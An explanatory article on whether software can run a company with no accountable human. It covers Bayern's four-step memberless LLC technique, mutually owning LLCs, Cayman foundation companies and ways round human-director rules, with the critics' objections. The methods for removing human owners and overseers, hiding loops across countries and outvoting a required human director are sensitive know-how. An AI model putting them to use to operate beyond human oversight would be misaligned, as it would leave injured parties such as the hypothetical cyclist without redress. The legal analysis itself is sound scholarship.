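# Memberless LLCs and DAOs: can software run a company with no accountable human in it?

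## What a company is in law, and what LLCs and DAOs are

A limited liability company, or LLC, is a form of business available in every US state. It can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and its owners, called members, do not owe its debts merely because they own it. A memberless LLC is one that continues after its last member has gone, so nobody owns it. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group or venture that keeps its rules and funds in programs on a blockchain, usually with votes by the people who hold its tokens. Since 2014 some legal scholars have argued that a memberless LLC would let software run a company with no human in it. Wyoming and other states have passed laws that let a DAO register as a company. Both developments leave open who is accountable for harm the business does.

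### Legal personality

An LLC is a legal entity, or legal person, which is something other than a human being that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. So the money in the company's bank account belongs to the company, and an unpaid supplier sues the company. If the owners sell the company, it keeps its warehouse lease.

Legal systems create legal personality, and they have given a form of it to temples in India and a river in New Zealand as well as to companies. In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the British government on law reform, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations. Different kinds of legal person hold different bundles. A company, for example, can own land but cannot marry.

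Like the river, a company does not have to pass a test of intelligence to be a legal person. A company with foolish directors has the same capacity to sign a lease as one with brilliant directors. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, emphasizes this point in *Autonomous Organizations*, a book about how software might use company law. Bayern uses "legal personhood" to mean only the basic capacities of private law, such as owning, contracting and suing, and leaves aside constitutional rights like free speech. Those capacities don't require a mind, so Bayern sees no need to settle what intelligence or consciousness is before asking whether a program could use them. *AI and the Law* reports that some theorists have proposed thresholds of autonomy, awareness and intentionality for a new kind of legal person made specially for AI, though company law has never had thresholds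 of that sort.

A robot is not a legal person. Saudi Arabia announced "citizenship" for a robot called Sophia in 2017, which some commentators saw as publicity. Bayern accepts that a robot can't hold the title to a house, but argues that software could get much the same practical capacities as a legal person by running an LLC, which already has them.

### Limited liability and where it stops

American businesses choose Delaware's company law more often than any other state's. Under its limited liability rule, in the Delaware Code's section *Liability to third parties* (2023), an LLC's debts belong to the LLC alone, and no member or manager owes them "solely by reason of being a member or acting as a manager". A manager is anyone who runs the company's business, even if they own none of it.

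Suppose a baker is the sole owner of an LLC that has $20,000 in the bank and owes $50,000 for an oven. The supplier can take the $20,000, but it cannot take the baker's house to cover the rest, because the baker's only connection to the debt is owning the company that owes it.

The word "solely" limits the protection. If the baker runs a red light while delivering bread and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the baker personally for careless driving. The company will probably be liable as well, since the baker was on company business, but the baker remains liable. The LLC also would not protect a baker who had personally guaranteed payment for the oven. The *Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2006) is a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of lawyers whom the states appoint to draft such models. Its comments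 explain that liability for a wrong done on company business comes from "function or conduct" and not from status as a member or manager. A claim of this kind requires somebody who did something wrong, and that person is easy to find when a human was driving but may be much harder to find when software sent the van out.

Courts can also make an owner pay a company's debts if the owner abused the company form, which is called veil piercing. Usually, the owner has treated the company's money as personal money. In *Utzler v. Braca* (2009), a Connecticut appeals court approved piercing against a man who had put an LLC's funds into a mixed bank account and drawn on it for personal needs and unrelated projects. With ordinary corporations, courts also look at whether the owners skipped formalities such as meetings and minutes, but this matters little for LLCs, which people choose partly to avoid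 formalities. Running out of money is not by itself a reason to pierce a company's veil.

### How an LLC is formed and run

Every state has its own LLC statute. Delaware's matters because so many companies use it, and the 2006 model act matters because more than twenty states have based their LLC laws on it, by Bayern's count.

To form an LLC, someone signs a short certificate and delivers it to a state office, usually the Secretary of State's. According to NCCUSL, there is no other way to form one. The person who files need not become a member. Under the model act, that person can even file before the company has any members, but the certificate lapses if notice of a first member does not follow in time.

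The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* requires each LLC to keep a registered agent in the state to accept lawsuits and other legal papers and pass them on. The agent can be a Delaware resident, another company or the LLC itself. If an agent resigns and the LLC doesn't name a new one within 30 days, the state cancels its certificate.

Delaware requires little of an LLC, whose certificate of formation does not have to name any member or manager. In England, according to *AI and the Law*, a company that wants limited liability must disclose its directors and the people who have significant control over it, and must file accounts every year.

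The members can run the business themselves, which is the default under the model act, or they can appoint a manager. The manager may be an outsider and need not be human, because these statutes define "person" broadly. One LLC can manage another, for example. The Delaware Code's list of persons runs from natural persons through partnerships, trusts and governments to "any other individual or entity", but it does not name software.

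An LLC's operating agreement is the contract that sets almost all its other internal rules. (Delaware calls it a "limited liability company agreement".) A sole member can make one alone. It can be written, spoken or implied from how the members behave, and nobody has to file it, so a customer or someone the company has harmed may not know what it contains. The members can put almost anything in it. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* points out that an LLC could have a government as elaborate as that of the United States, with a two-chamber board and its own adjudicators. An operating agreement can also make rights depend on a computer program's output. Some already do this in a small way, by having software calculate the owners' pay with a formula that no human follows in detail.

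An operating agreement can override the default rules of LLC law but not the mandatory ones. Under the model act, for example, changing the agreement requires every member's consent by default, but the members can agree to require only a majority. They cannot agree that nobody may sue the company, because the rule that it can sue and be sued is mandatory. They also cannot use the agreement to reduce the rights the act gives to outsiders.

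Managers ordinarily owe fiduciary duties, meaning that they must act loyally and carefully toward the company and its members. States disagree about how far an operating agreement can reduce these duties. Delaware lets an agreement remove them altogether. NCCUSL's drafters rejected that approach as "ultra-contractarian", arguing that people with power over others' interests will find loopholes that no one foresaw when writing the contract. Their act lets members reduce the duties substantially, so long as the result is not "manifestly unreasonable", but an agreement can never authorize intentional misconduct.

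Bayern's case for the memberless LLC depends on treating the rule that dissolves an LLC left without members as a default, which the operating agreement can override, rather than as a mandatory rule.

### Which state's law applies

An LLC formed in one state can do business in all the others. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of formation governs the company's internal rules wherever it does business. The Iowa Code's *Governing law* section (2024), a typical enacted version, applies Iowa law to the internal affairs of an Iowa LLC and to the liability of its members and managers in those capacities.

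NCCUSL's drafters concede that the term "internal affairs" has no exact boundary. It certainly covers the meaning of the operating agreement, and dealings among the members or between them and a manager. Members' liability to outsiders is arguably not an internal affair, so the drafters wrote a separate rule for it. In their view, the law of the state of formation should still govern that liability except in extraordinary circumstances.

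If a van owned by a company formed in Wyoming hits someone in Ohio, Wyoming law decides who had the right to appoint the company's manager and whether a member owes the company's debts merely as a member. Ohio's accident law ordinarily decides how carefully the van had to be driven. The doctrine therefore lets a form of company allowed by one permissive state operate anywhere in the country, but it doesn't exempt the company from local rules on conduct such as driving.

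### Smart contracts, tokens and DAOs

DAOs started from a wish to do without company law. They are built on the blockchain, a record that many computers hold and update together with no central administrator. In principle, nobody can feasibly alter an entry once it is recorded, although Bayern points out that people have modified some blockchains.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that carries out transactions when set conditions are met. For example, it might pay a courier when a scanner records that a parcel has arrived. Despite the name, a smart contract is not in itself a legal contract, though two parties can use one to carry out a contract they have made.

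Governance tokens are digital units, recorded on the blockchain, that give their holders votes on matters such as how to spend a common fund or whether to change the code. Because people can buy and sell the tokens, the voters may change from day to day, and some may be known to the others only by a string of characters.

The Law Commission's *Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs)* (2024), a summary of a study for the British government, describes DAOs as internet-based organizations that coordinate people and resources through rules written in code. People have used the term for a small group of artists and for a lending platform with more than 100,000 token holders. In the ideal version, code runs as much as possible and the token holders decide the rest together, without a board or a boss.

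The Law Commission found that most DAOs are neither fully autonomous nor fully decentralized, and that in many of them a central group, often the original developers, keeps a good deal of control. The word "autonomous" in the name is therefore a poor guide to whether humans are in charge. It also has a different meaning for AI agents, which are software systems that make decisions and act toward goals without routine human supervision, whereas a smart contract follows conditions that somebody fixed beforehand.

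The Law Commission places DAOs on a spectrum. "Pure" DAOs, which avoid every recognized legal form, are at one end, and ordinary registered entities that use blockchain tools are at the other. Many DAOs fall in between and set up a legal wrapper, a registered entity that can sign contracts and hold property for the DAO. One motive is fear of personal liability, since a US court has treated an unregistered DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that people can sue even though it never registered.

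### Who manages, who owns, who pays

In arguments about companies without people, three questions are often confused: who manages the business, who owns it, and who pays when it cannot cover its debts. A baker who trades without a company does all three. Once the baker forms an LLC and hires a manager, the manager runs the shop, the baker owns the company, and the company pays its debts until its money runs out. In the ideal DAO, the token holders own and manage the business together, and who pays depends heavily on whether they registered a legal entity.

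Settling one of these points does not settle the others. An LLC whose only member has handed every decision to a program still has an owner. Removing the owner too would not settle what a creditor could collect, or whether the programmer would be liable for writing the program badly.

A hypothetical accident illustrates the differences. Software runs a parcel-delivery business, taking orders, sending out vehicles and paying bills. The business has $60,000 in assets. One of its vehicles injures a cyclist, who sues and wins $400,000. Without insurance, $340,000 remains unpaid even if the cyclist collects all the business's assets.

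The victim in this example is a cyclist because a cyclist never chose to deal with the business and had no chance to ask who was responsible for its debts. A supplier could have looked into the business's finances beforehand, asked for cash or insisted that somebody guarantee the bill. Whether anyone owes the cyclist the missing $340,000 depends on the legal form of the business and on what the people involved with it did.

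## The argument that an LLC can exist with no members

### A corporation that owns itself

In his 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that bought back its own shares until it had no shareholders left, then continued to do business without an owner. Corporations often buy back some of their shares, so only the last purchase would be unusual. Dan-Cohen thought of the modern corporation as "a machine endowed with artificial intelligence", and such a machine has no obvious need for shareholders to keep it running.

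Almost thirty years later, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) connected this idea with Bitcoin, a digital currency that people can send over the internet without a bank. Trading programs were already moving large sums by buying and selling shares with little supervision, but they used accounts in the name of a person or a company because banks have to check who their customers are. To spend bitcoin, a program needs only the right cryptographic key.

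Bayern's first example is a program that spreads from computer to computer like a virus but sells something useful, such as backup storage. Customers pay it in bitcoin, which it spends on disk space and processing time. The second example is software that runs a network of vending machines. It can't refill the machines itself, but it can hire someone to do so, check that the work is complete and then pay them.

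Bayern suggests that some programmers would build a working business for the technical challenge, even though they would give up the profits, and that customers might fund one themselves to get a service at cost. People already set up grocery cooperatives and nonprofit hospitals without expecting a profit.

Bitcoin lets software hold money, but it doesn't give software legal capacity. The vending program could not own the machines, lease a spot in a railway station or sue a wholesaler who cheated it. Anyone it harmed would struggle to find a defendant. An LLC can own property, sign leases and sue, and anyone it harms can sue it by serving its registered agent. Bayern therefore proposed putting the program in charge of an LLC and then removing the human owner.

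### The 90-day rule

LLCs sometimes lose their last member without anyone planning it. Bayern gives the example of a company that holds a family's assets. When one parent dies, the other becomes the sole member. When the second parent dies, the children who meet a certain condition have thirty days to decide whether to join. During that time the company may have no members.

Under section 701(a)(3) of the 2006 model act, a company can go without members temporarily but dissolves after 90 consecutive days. A founder who wants software to run a memberless company indefinitely has to override that rule.

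Section 110(c) of the act lists its mandatory rules. Bayern found that the list protects a court's power to dissolve a company at a member's request, for example over fraud or oppression, but does not mention the 90-day rule. Minnesota's version, published by the state's Revisor of Statutes, has the same gap. The Minnesota statute bars an operating agreement from interfering with court-ordered dissolution under clauses (4) and (5) of the state's dissolution section, but its list omits clause (3), which contains the 90-day rule. On Bayern's reading, an agreement could therefore replace the 90 days with 90 years or remove the rule altogether.

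In 2014 Bayern conceded that the drafters might have left the 90-day rule off the mandatory list by oversight. That explanation is harder to accept because they had left it off again when they revised the act in 2013. Their official comment on section 701, quoted in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019), describes the whole section as default rules except for dissolution by a court or by the state's administrative process. More recent state laws follow the same pattern. Of the grounds for dissolution, Arkansas's list (in the copy on the legal site Counsel Stack) and Vermont's current list (from the Vermont Legislature) protect only those for court-ordered dissolution.

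So the drafters knew that members could change the 90-day rule by agreement. It is less clear whether they expected anyone to abolish it. They could have been thinking only of modest changes, such as a family extending the period to a year because a dispute over a will is moving slowly, and not of software at all. But the act sets no upper limit on the period, so a judge who wanted to impose one would have no limit in the text to apply.

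Some courts hesitate to treat a statute's silence as permission. The blog New York Business Divorce describes an appeals court that refused to let an operating agreement waive a member's right to seek dissolution in court, because nothing in that state's LLC act expressly allowed such a waiver. Matthew Scherer, who published several essays against Bayern's proposal, made a similar argument about the model act. By Bayern's account, Scherer held that an operating agreement cannot decide when a company must dissolve, because the act never authorizes it to. Bayern replies that under the act, the agreement governs the company's activities except where the mandatory list forbids it. The 2013 comment supports Bayern here. The appeals court's decision is also a poor guide to the 90-day rule, since it concerned a judge's power to dissolve a company, which the model act specifically protects.

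Under New York's LLC statute, a company dissolves when it has no members, subject to exceptions that allow 180 days or "such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Dalton Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes Bayern's view that the other period could be a million years. This is bolder than the argument from the model act. The period starts when the last member's membership ends, which suggests that it is meant for finding a successor, and a judge might doubt that this could require a million years. Virginia's statute is more permissive. According to Bayern, it lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default limit on how long a company can go without them.

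The evidence for Delaware is less direct. A Vermont court's opinion, available on Justia (2009), describes the five events that dissolve an LLC under Delaware's act as default rules. The law firm Morris James reports that members of a Delaware company can waive the right to ask a court for dissolution, which the model act would not allow. Both sources fit Delaware's general preference for freedom of contract, but neither concerns a company that had lost its last member.

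### How the last member leaves

Bayern describes a four-step technique. Suppose a founder wants to use it for the parcel-delivery business, with its vehicles, software and $60,000 in assets.

First, the founder files a certificate to form an LLC and becomes its only member. This is routine.

Second, the founder adopts an operating agreement under which the delivery software determines the company's actions. In a state that follows the model act, the agreement also has to remove the 90-day rule.

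Third, the founder transfers the vehicles, the computers and any rights in the software to the company. A founder who kept the copyright could threaten to withdraw permission to use the software, and so control the company without being a member.

Fourth, the founder withdraws, or "dissociates" in LLC statutes. The company then has no members, and its operating agreement still gives legal effect to the software's decisions.

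Only the fourth step is seriously controversial. It also distinguishes the arrangement from an ordinary company with a lot of automation. A founder who stayed on as sole member could usually rewrite the agreement at any time, overrule the software and take the profits. Bayern calls an arrangement with a sole member fragile because it depends on that person's continued cooperation.

The founder also has to decide where the company's money will go. Under the model act's default rule, quoted in a footnote to Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017), an LLC's payouts go in equal shares to "members and dissociated members". A founder who left without changing that rule could still be entitled to whatever the company paid out. The agreement can override the default, for example by requiring the company to reinvest its earnings or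 spend them on an outside purpose.

Once the founder has left, software manages the delivery company and nobody owns it. The company still owes its own debts. Regulators can still fine it, and the state can dissolve it if it doesn't make its required filings. Anyone it hires can keep working with whatever powers the operating agreement gives them.

Lawsuits are a practical difficulty, because a court can rule against a defendant who never responds. Bayern acknowledged in his 2014 essay that software of the time probably couldn't handle a lawsuit. The 2019 essay suggests that the founder hire a lawyer in advance, with authority only to defend the company. If the injured cyclist's papers reached the company's registered agent and the software ignored them, the cyclist would probably win by default, but could still collect only $60,000 from the company. The founder's withdrawal does not settle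 whether the founder is personally liable for starting the business.

### How an agreement can follow a program

The second step depends on Bayern's argument, in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any "discernible" state of an algorithm. Bayern, Burri and colleagues call this the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*.

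The principle relies on conditions, which are common in contracts. A seller might have to deliver 500,000 plastic forks only if its supply is large enough. Bayern points out that a programmer would recognize this as an if-statement, which makes a program do one thing when a test succeeds and another when it fails. Parties can legally make the condition as complicated as they like, as long as a court can find out whether it has been met. An electricity meter already produces a binding bill without any human deciding what the customer owes.

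An operating agreement can use the same device on a larger scale. It might provide that the delivery company will buy any vehicle the software orders. If a dealer later sues for payment, the court needs to know only whether the software issued the order, not why. A reliable record of the software's output would therefore probably be enough, even if the software were a neural network whose reasoning nobody could follow.

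The same clause would work for a simple price-comparison program, and Bayern says the technique could even give legal effect to an animal's behavior, if a court could verify the behavior. Identifying the system precisely in the agreement matters more than how sophisticated the system is. If two copies of the delivery software issued conflicting orders, or if a thief had altered one of them, a judge would have to decide which output counted, and a one-line agreement to obey "the software" would not help much.

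Lauren Scholz, a law professor at Florida State, has argued that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern answers that American courts enforce much vaguer agreements and that the drafter can always add detail. The book also notes that courts refuse to enforce contracts that are too vague, but no established rule makes a contract void merely because a judge would need too much effort to work out what it requires.

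A harder objection comes from agency law, the law on how one person acts for another. The American Law Institute's influential 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a program cannot be an agent or have agents of its own. Bayern tries to avoid this problem by making the LLC the legal person and treating the software's decisions as part of the company's internal rules. Powell favors recognizing such a company, but thinks agency law has not yet settled how to classify it. It is registered as a legal person, though a skeptic could call it a computer program "masquerading" as one.

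### Whether the definition of an LLC requires a member

Scherer's main legal objection, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), is based on how statutes define an LLC. New York's act defines it as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so Scherer argued that a company with no members is no longer an LLC, whatever its operating agreement says.

Bayern has a good answer to the objection that New York's definition of an LLC requires members. The definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same act lets a company go without members for a time under certain conditions. That section would be pointless if the definition made this impossible. The drafters of uniform state laws have also had a rule since 1953 against putting substantive requirements into definitions.

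The same dispute had already come up over partnerships, which the model partnership act defines as an association of two or more persons. Robert Hillman, a law professor, argued that a partnership must therefore dissolve when only one partner remains. Donald Weidner, who had helped draft the act, replied that Hillman was treating the definition as a dissolution rule, when the act had separate articles on how partnerships break up.

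Scherer also argued that the model act requires an LLC to have either members or managers running it. But the act defines a member-managed company as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so a company with no members and no manager is "member-managed" by definition. In an earlier version of the argument, Scherer took New York's use of "him or her" for a manager as a sign that managers must be human. But companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, and statutes often use such pronouns for companies as well as people.

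These replies show that an LLC can exist for a while without members. Bayern adds that many already do. Lawyers sometimes form "shelf" companies and keep them until a client needs one, and the model act's drafters chose to allow this after considerable debate. North Carolina removed its requirement that an LLC have "one or more initial members."

The examples of a shelf company and a family company whose last parent has died don't quite show that an LLC can exist forever without members, because the first is expected to get its first owner and the second its next one. Bayern asks why a definition that permits a gap of 180 days should limit how long a gap can last. A court could answer that a gap comes between two owners, so a company designed never to have another owner isn't in a gap.

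German lawyers have argued for more than a century about whether a company can exist without members. Max Hachenburg wrote in 1915 that a German limited company could survive indefinitely after losing all its members, and some scholars still agree. Others consider such a company illegal from the start. According to Bayern and colleagues, the prevailing opinion is that it can exist only for a transitional period before closing. One of the main objections to a permanent "Kein-Mann-GmbH", or no-man company, is that it would have nobody to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues observe that software could remove that objection, although German law requires a company's directors to be human. Swiss and British companies also need at least one human in charge. The American LLC has no such requirement, so Bayern's argument is mostly about the United States.

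If Scherer is right and the company does dissolve, it enters a period called winding up, during which it collects what it is owed, pays its debts and can still sue and be sued. Winding up can take years, and people who are not members can carry it out. Bayern suggests that an algorithm could control a company during this period too. This is true but of limited use to a founder, because winding up is meant to close the business, and a delivery company that kept taking new orders for ten years would not appear to be closing.

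### An agreement with nobody left in it

Another difficulty is that an operating agreement is a contract, and it may no longer be an agreement once the founder, the only member who made it, withdraws.

In states that follow the model act, a sole member can make an operating agreement alone. That agreement probably remains in effect after the founder leaves, because it also binds the company, which continues to exist. Bayern notes that Minnesota's act even provides for an LLC that has an operating agreement but has not yet acquired its first member.

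The argument is harder to make in New York. The law firm Stradley Ronon's *Drawing the Line* describes a court decision that an LLC that has not signed its own operating agreement is not a party to it. The decision depended on the state's definition of an operating agreement as a written agreement among the members. If a New York founder signed alone and then withdrew, the agreement would have no remaining party. The founder could easily guard against this by having the company sign too, which the instructions in Bayern and colleagues allow for. Even then, the founder would have to persuade a court that an agreement "among the members" can stay in force after all of them have left.

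There may be no one to enforce a valid operating agreement. Members normally notice when a manager ignores the agreement, and they can go to court. If an engineer at the delivery company quietly replaced the software's decisions with their own, they would be breaking the company's rules, but there would be no member to object. The founder could give an outsider the right to intervene, but that would restore human oversight, which some founders might welcome and others would see as defeating the purpose.

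Changing the agreement is also difficult when there are no members to consent. If the agreement names version 3 of the delivery software and that version has a serious fault, the company might be unable to replace it. The model act allows an agreement to make amendments depend on an outsider's approval or on some condition, but the founder would need to write such a clause before leaving.

### Whether a court would call the result absurd

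Courts sometimes refuse to apply the literal words of a statute when the result would be absurd. Bayern thinks Scherer's criticism really rests on the idea that judges will do so here, refusing to accept a company that consists of software and a filing at the Secretary of State's office even if each step is lawful.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki considered such companies a danger to humanity but did not share Scherer's doubts about their legality. LoPucki wrote in 2018 that Bayern had shown how anyone could create one.

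Bayern says that a bad enough outcome would be a reason to reject a literal reading. In the 2019 essay, he asks what exactly that outcome would be and how it would come before a judge. For example, a robot's LLC might buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors could discover that no human owns the company and go to court. If the judge declared the sale void, the seller might get back a more valuable house and keep the $350,000 as well, which would be unfair at least to the company's creditors. The neighbors would have suffered no legal wrong, so it is unclear what claim they could bring.

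The example is effective partly because Bayern chose plaintiffs who have lost nothing. The cyclist in the delivery accident is still owed $340,000, and so has good reason to argue that the founder's withdrawal was invalid or that the company should have dissolved long ago. A court is more likely to examine the fourth step in a case like this than in a complaint about robot neighbors, and the judge may be more sympathetic. Winning the argument would not by itself make the founder pay, since members have limited liability.

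Bayern's other arguments concern where a court would draw the line. Suppose an LLC has 1,000 members who don't know one another, each of whom accepted a small payment to join. Its operating agreement lets the software run everything unless 990 members vote to interfere, but 20 members have promised to vote no on every proposal, so at most 980 could vote yes. The LLC satisfies any rule that it must have members, but they have no control over it. Bayern sees little reason for a court to accept this LLC and reject a memberless one. Two LLCs could also own each other, so that each had a member but no humans were involved as members.

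This argument is persuasive about control but weaker about ownership. The 1,000 members could still have rights to information or to a share of the money, and one of them might ask a court to dissolve the company. Nobody has those rights in a memberless LLC. Bayern suggests that the founder could ask the members to sign private contracts promising not to interfere or seek dissolution, but that amounts to admitting that members can cause trouble that a memberless LLC would avoid.

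Bayern's argument has some historical support. In 1938 the legal writer Warner Fuller observed that American company statutes, taken at face value, offered little authority for a corporation with only one shareholder. Lawyers regarded such companies as a loophole, but they are now ordinary. More recently, Vermont passed a law that lets certain LLCs govern themselves "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology, which is hard to reconcile with a general public policy against software running companies. But in passing that law, the legislature did not necessarily decide that a company can exist without owners.

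A memberless LLC could also have a purpose that few judges would find absurd. Bayern suggests a fund that awards grants to anyone who produces a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Humans would benefit from the fund, and its founders might want it to have no members with the power to change its rules, so that neither they nor their successors could ever favor their friends.

### The lack of a test case

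There is no known court ruling on a software-run LLC with no members, and no known company of this kind. Bayern's 2014 and 2019 essays do not name one. In Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern said the ideas "already work today", but acknowledged that everything in law is open to dispute.

The closest known dispute involved an ordinary family and an Iowa LLC whose sole member had died. *Trouble Down on the Farm*, an article from the New York law firm Farrell Fritz, describes the case. The operating agreement ended his membership at death but did not name his children as the next members, and it left Iowa's 90-day default rules in place. Like Bayern, the article treats those rules as ones the agreement could have changed, but this family needed a change that provided a new owner.

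A memberless LLC could exist without attracting attention, since an LLC's public filings generally need not show who its members are. Bayern notes that a dishonest founder could claim the company had a member when it had none. The truth would most likely come out in a lawsuit, so a court would first test the founder's reading of the statute when someone's money depended on the outcome.

Bayern and Powell acknowledge that a state could block the technique by amending its LLC act. In a state that follows the model act, adding the 90-day rule to the mandatory list would close the most direct route. But one state's amendment would have little effect elsewhere, because a founder could form the company in another state, and under the internal affairs doctrine that state's membership rules would apply wherever the company operated.

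## Other ways to set up a company that nobody owns

A founder who fears that a court would reject an LLC with no members can make a second company its member. The second company needs an owner too, and the simplest solution is for the two to own each other.

### Two companies that own each other

In Bayern's 2019 essay, the founder of the parcel-delivery business forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that puts the delivery software in control. The two LLCs then admit each other as members, and the founder withdraws from both.

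| Step | Members of A | Members of B |
|---|---|---|
| The founder forms both companies | Founder | Founder |
| Each company admits the other | Founder and B | Founder and A |
| The founder withdraws from both | B | A |

Each company ends up with one member, so the 90-day rule never applies. Both companies also satisfy New York's definition of an LLC, which was the basis of Scherer's main objection. A judge could still call the arrangement absurd, because the circle contains no human, but the membership rules would no longer support that conclusion.

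The circular ownership does not help the injured cyclist. If A owns the vehicles and the $60,000, the cyclist can collect up to the value of those assets from A. B does not owe the rest, because it is only a member of A. Even if a court pierced the veil, B would have nothing to pay with except its membership in A.

Corporation law has long restricted loops of this kind. Directors who wanted to keep their jobs could have a subsidiary buy shares in its parent and vote them for the existing board. Delaware's corporation statute therefore bars a majority-owned subsidiary from voting its shares in its parent. Bayern points out that the typical LLC statute has no such rule. Even the Delaware rule leaves the ownership intact, and A and B would not need to vote because their operating agreements leave every decision to the software.

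LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, argued that an ordinary corporation could suit software. Bayern had thought it unsuitable because a corporation's directors must be human. Delaware's statute, however, gives a corporation a board of directors unless its founding certificate provides otherwise. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, with a certificate stating that it had no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. Delaware accepted the filing, which is some evidence for LoPucki's reading, though much weaker evidence than a court's ruling in a contested case.

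LoPucki's corporate loop differs slightly from Bayern's. Two corporations manage each other, and the parent holds all the subsidiary's shares but issues none of its own. A court might still treat the founder as the parent's owner, since a few courts have treated a corporation's founders as its owners even when it never issued shares. To avoid this, LoPucki suggests that the founder act through another company, which would give up any claim to the shares and then dissolve.

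Some countries forbid loops. By LoPucki's account, British law bars a company from being a member of its own holding company and voids any transfer of shares for that purpose. Switzerland has a similar ban. LoPucki compared eight foreign jurisdictions, choosing in each the common type of business entity most open to control by software, and found no ban for a German GmbH (the German equivalent of an LLC), a Chinese or Japanese LLC, an Indian limited liability partnership or a Cayman Islands LLC. Most of the eight record who owns each company, so an official could discover a loop by looking up both halves. A loop through several countries would be harder to detect.

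### Foundations, purpose trusts and Cayman foundation companies

A Swiss foundation has no owners by design. It is a fund of property that its founder dedicates to a purpose, and it cannot have members. Bayern and colleagues consider how it might suit a founder who wants software to preserve an archive of the internet forever and does not trust people to keep the project going. They conclude that Swiss law would probably accept this purpose, since the archive would benefit the public.

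The foundation still needs a board of trustees, all of them human, and the Swiss government expects at least three. A public authority also supervises the foundation for as long as it exists.

A delivery business would fit less easily into a Swiss foundation, which can own a business but cannot seek profit for its own sake. Swiss law tolerates eccentric purposes, but a foundation must have beneficiaries. Bayern and colleagues think that a foundation might be unlawful if its only purpose were to keep a piece of software running for the software's own sake.

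A purpose trust also has no owner in the ordinary sense. A trust is usually not a legal entity. A trustee holds the property and must use it as the terms of the trust direct. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue a trustee who doesn't. A purpose trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so the laws that allow one commonly require an enforcer, who can take the trustee to court. Software can't be a trustee or an enforcer because it has no legal capacity. A company often can be either, and the humans involved are then the people who run that company.

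The closest match to Bayern's memberless LLC is the Cayman Islands foundation company. The *Foundation Companies Act (2025 Revision)* (2025) lets such a company continue without members if its founding document permits this and it keeps at least one supervisor. The act also provides that losing its members does not affect the company's existence or powers, so a founder would not have to argue about default rules or definitions. The company's purposes need not benefit anyone else, so the Swiss difficulty about beneficiaries does not arise either.

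LoPucki wrote that none of the eight foreign jurisdictions, including the Cayman Islands, permitted memberless entities. That was too broad, since Cayman had passed its foundation company law in 2017.

The supervisor of a Cayman foundation company has a right to attend and vote at general meetings. The post may provide little oversight, because the act does not require supervisors to have any duty to supervise, and a director can hold the post. The company must also have a secretary at all times who holds a license or permit to provide company management services in the islands. A secretary who wants to leave stays in office until a qualified replacement takes over. Jersey's 2009 foundations law has a comparable post, a "qualified member" of the council that runs each foundation.

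If the founder of the delivery business wanted to give the vehicles and the $60,000 to a Cayman foundation company, the company could not accept them until its secretary had confirmed that there appeared to be no objection under the laws against money laundering and terrorism. Directors who ignored this rule could go to prison for up to five years. So could a director who knowingly let the company give away assets when this would leave it unable to pay its debts. This second rule might help the cyclist if someone tried to give away the company's assets after the accident, but it would not add to the $60,000.

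The Cayman act also provides a way to change the rules once no members are left, which Bayern's founder has to arrange in advance. A court can rewrite a foundation company's constitution when its purposes become impossible, unlawful or obsolete and nobody has fixed them or has the power to. The secretary can normally ask the court to do this.

The laws on ownerless entities give the owners' job of watching the managers to someone else, such as a trustee, a supervisor, an enforcer or a public authority, so an entity without owners can still need several people. The Cayman rules are looser than the Swiss ones, because the sections that create the posts of supervisor and secretary refer to a "person" without specifying a human. A licensed firm could serve as secretary, but its staff would risk losing a license.

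### Human directors in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

In the comparative study, Bayern and five European co-authors examined whether software could run a company under German, Swiss or British law without a human in charge. They found ways for software to make a company's decisions in all three countries, but none of the three allowed software to be a director.

A German GmbH can lose its last member by, for example, buying back all its own shares or inheriting them from its sole owner. Hachenburg began the old dispute over whether it could then last indefinitely. The law is much clearer that only a human can be a director. Some lawyers have challenged this rule as unconstitutional, but Germany's Constitutional Court upheld a similar one in 2016.

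The study also states that a GmbH's member must be human, which appears to be a mistake. The statute it quotes says only "person", LoPucki found that companies can be members, and German corporate groups routinely own GmbH subsidiaries. Two GmbHs might therefore be able to own each other, but each would still need a human director.

German law also discourages the owners from leaving that director idle. LoPucki quotes a provision that makes shareholders liable to the company if they deliberately or through gross negligence let a person who is not allowed to be a director run it. The provision may not cover software, which is not a "person", but a court could still apply it by reasoning that letting software run the company is worse than letting an ineligible person run it.

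Swiss stock corporations and LLCs need at least one member and one human in charge. Swiss law does not stop that human from leaving management decisions to software. A director who properly delegates to human managers is liable only for choosing, instructing or monitoring them badly, but Bayern and colleagues warn that a court might refuse this protection to a director who delegated to software and treat the software's decisions as the director's own. They suggest that the shareholders could promise to cover the director's losses, though such a promise would be worth little if the shareholder were another company with no money.

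The British rules have been changing for more than a decade. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, every company needs at least one director who is a natural person (a human), but its other directors can be companies. LoPucki noticed that a founder could evade this rule by appointing one human and two companies, which could outvote the human at every meeting.

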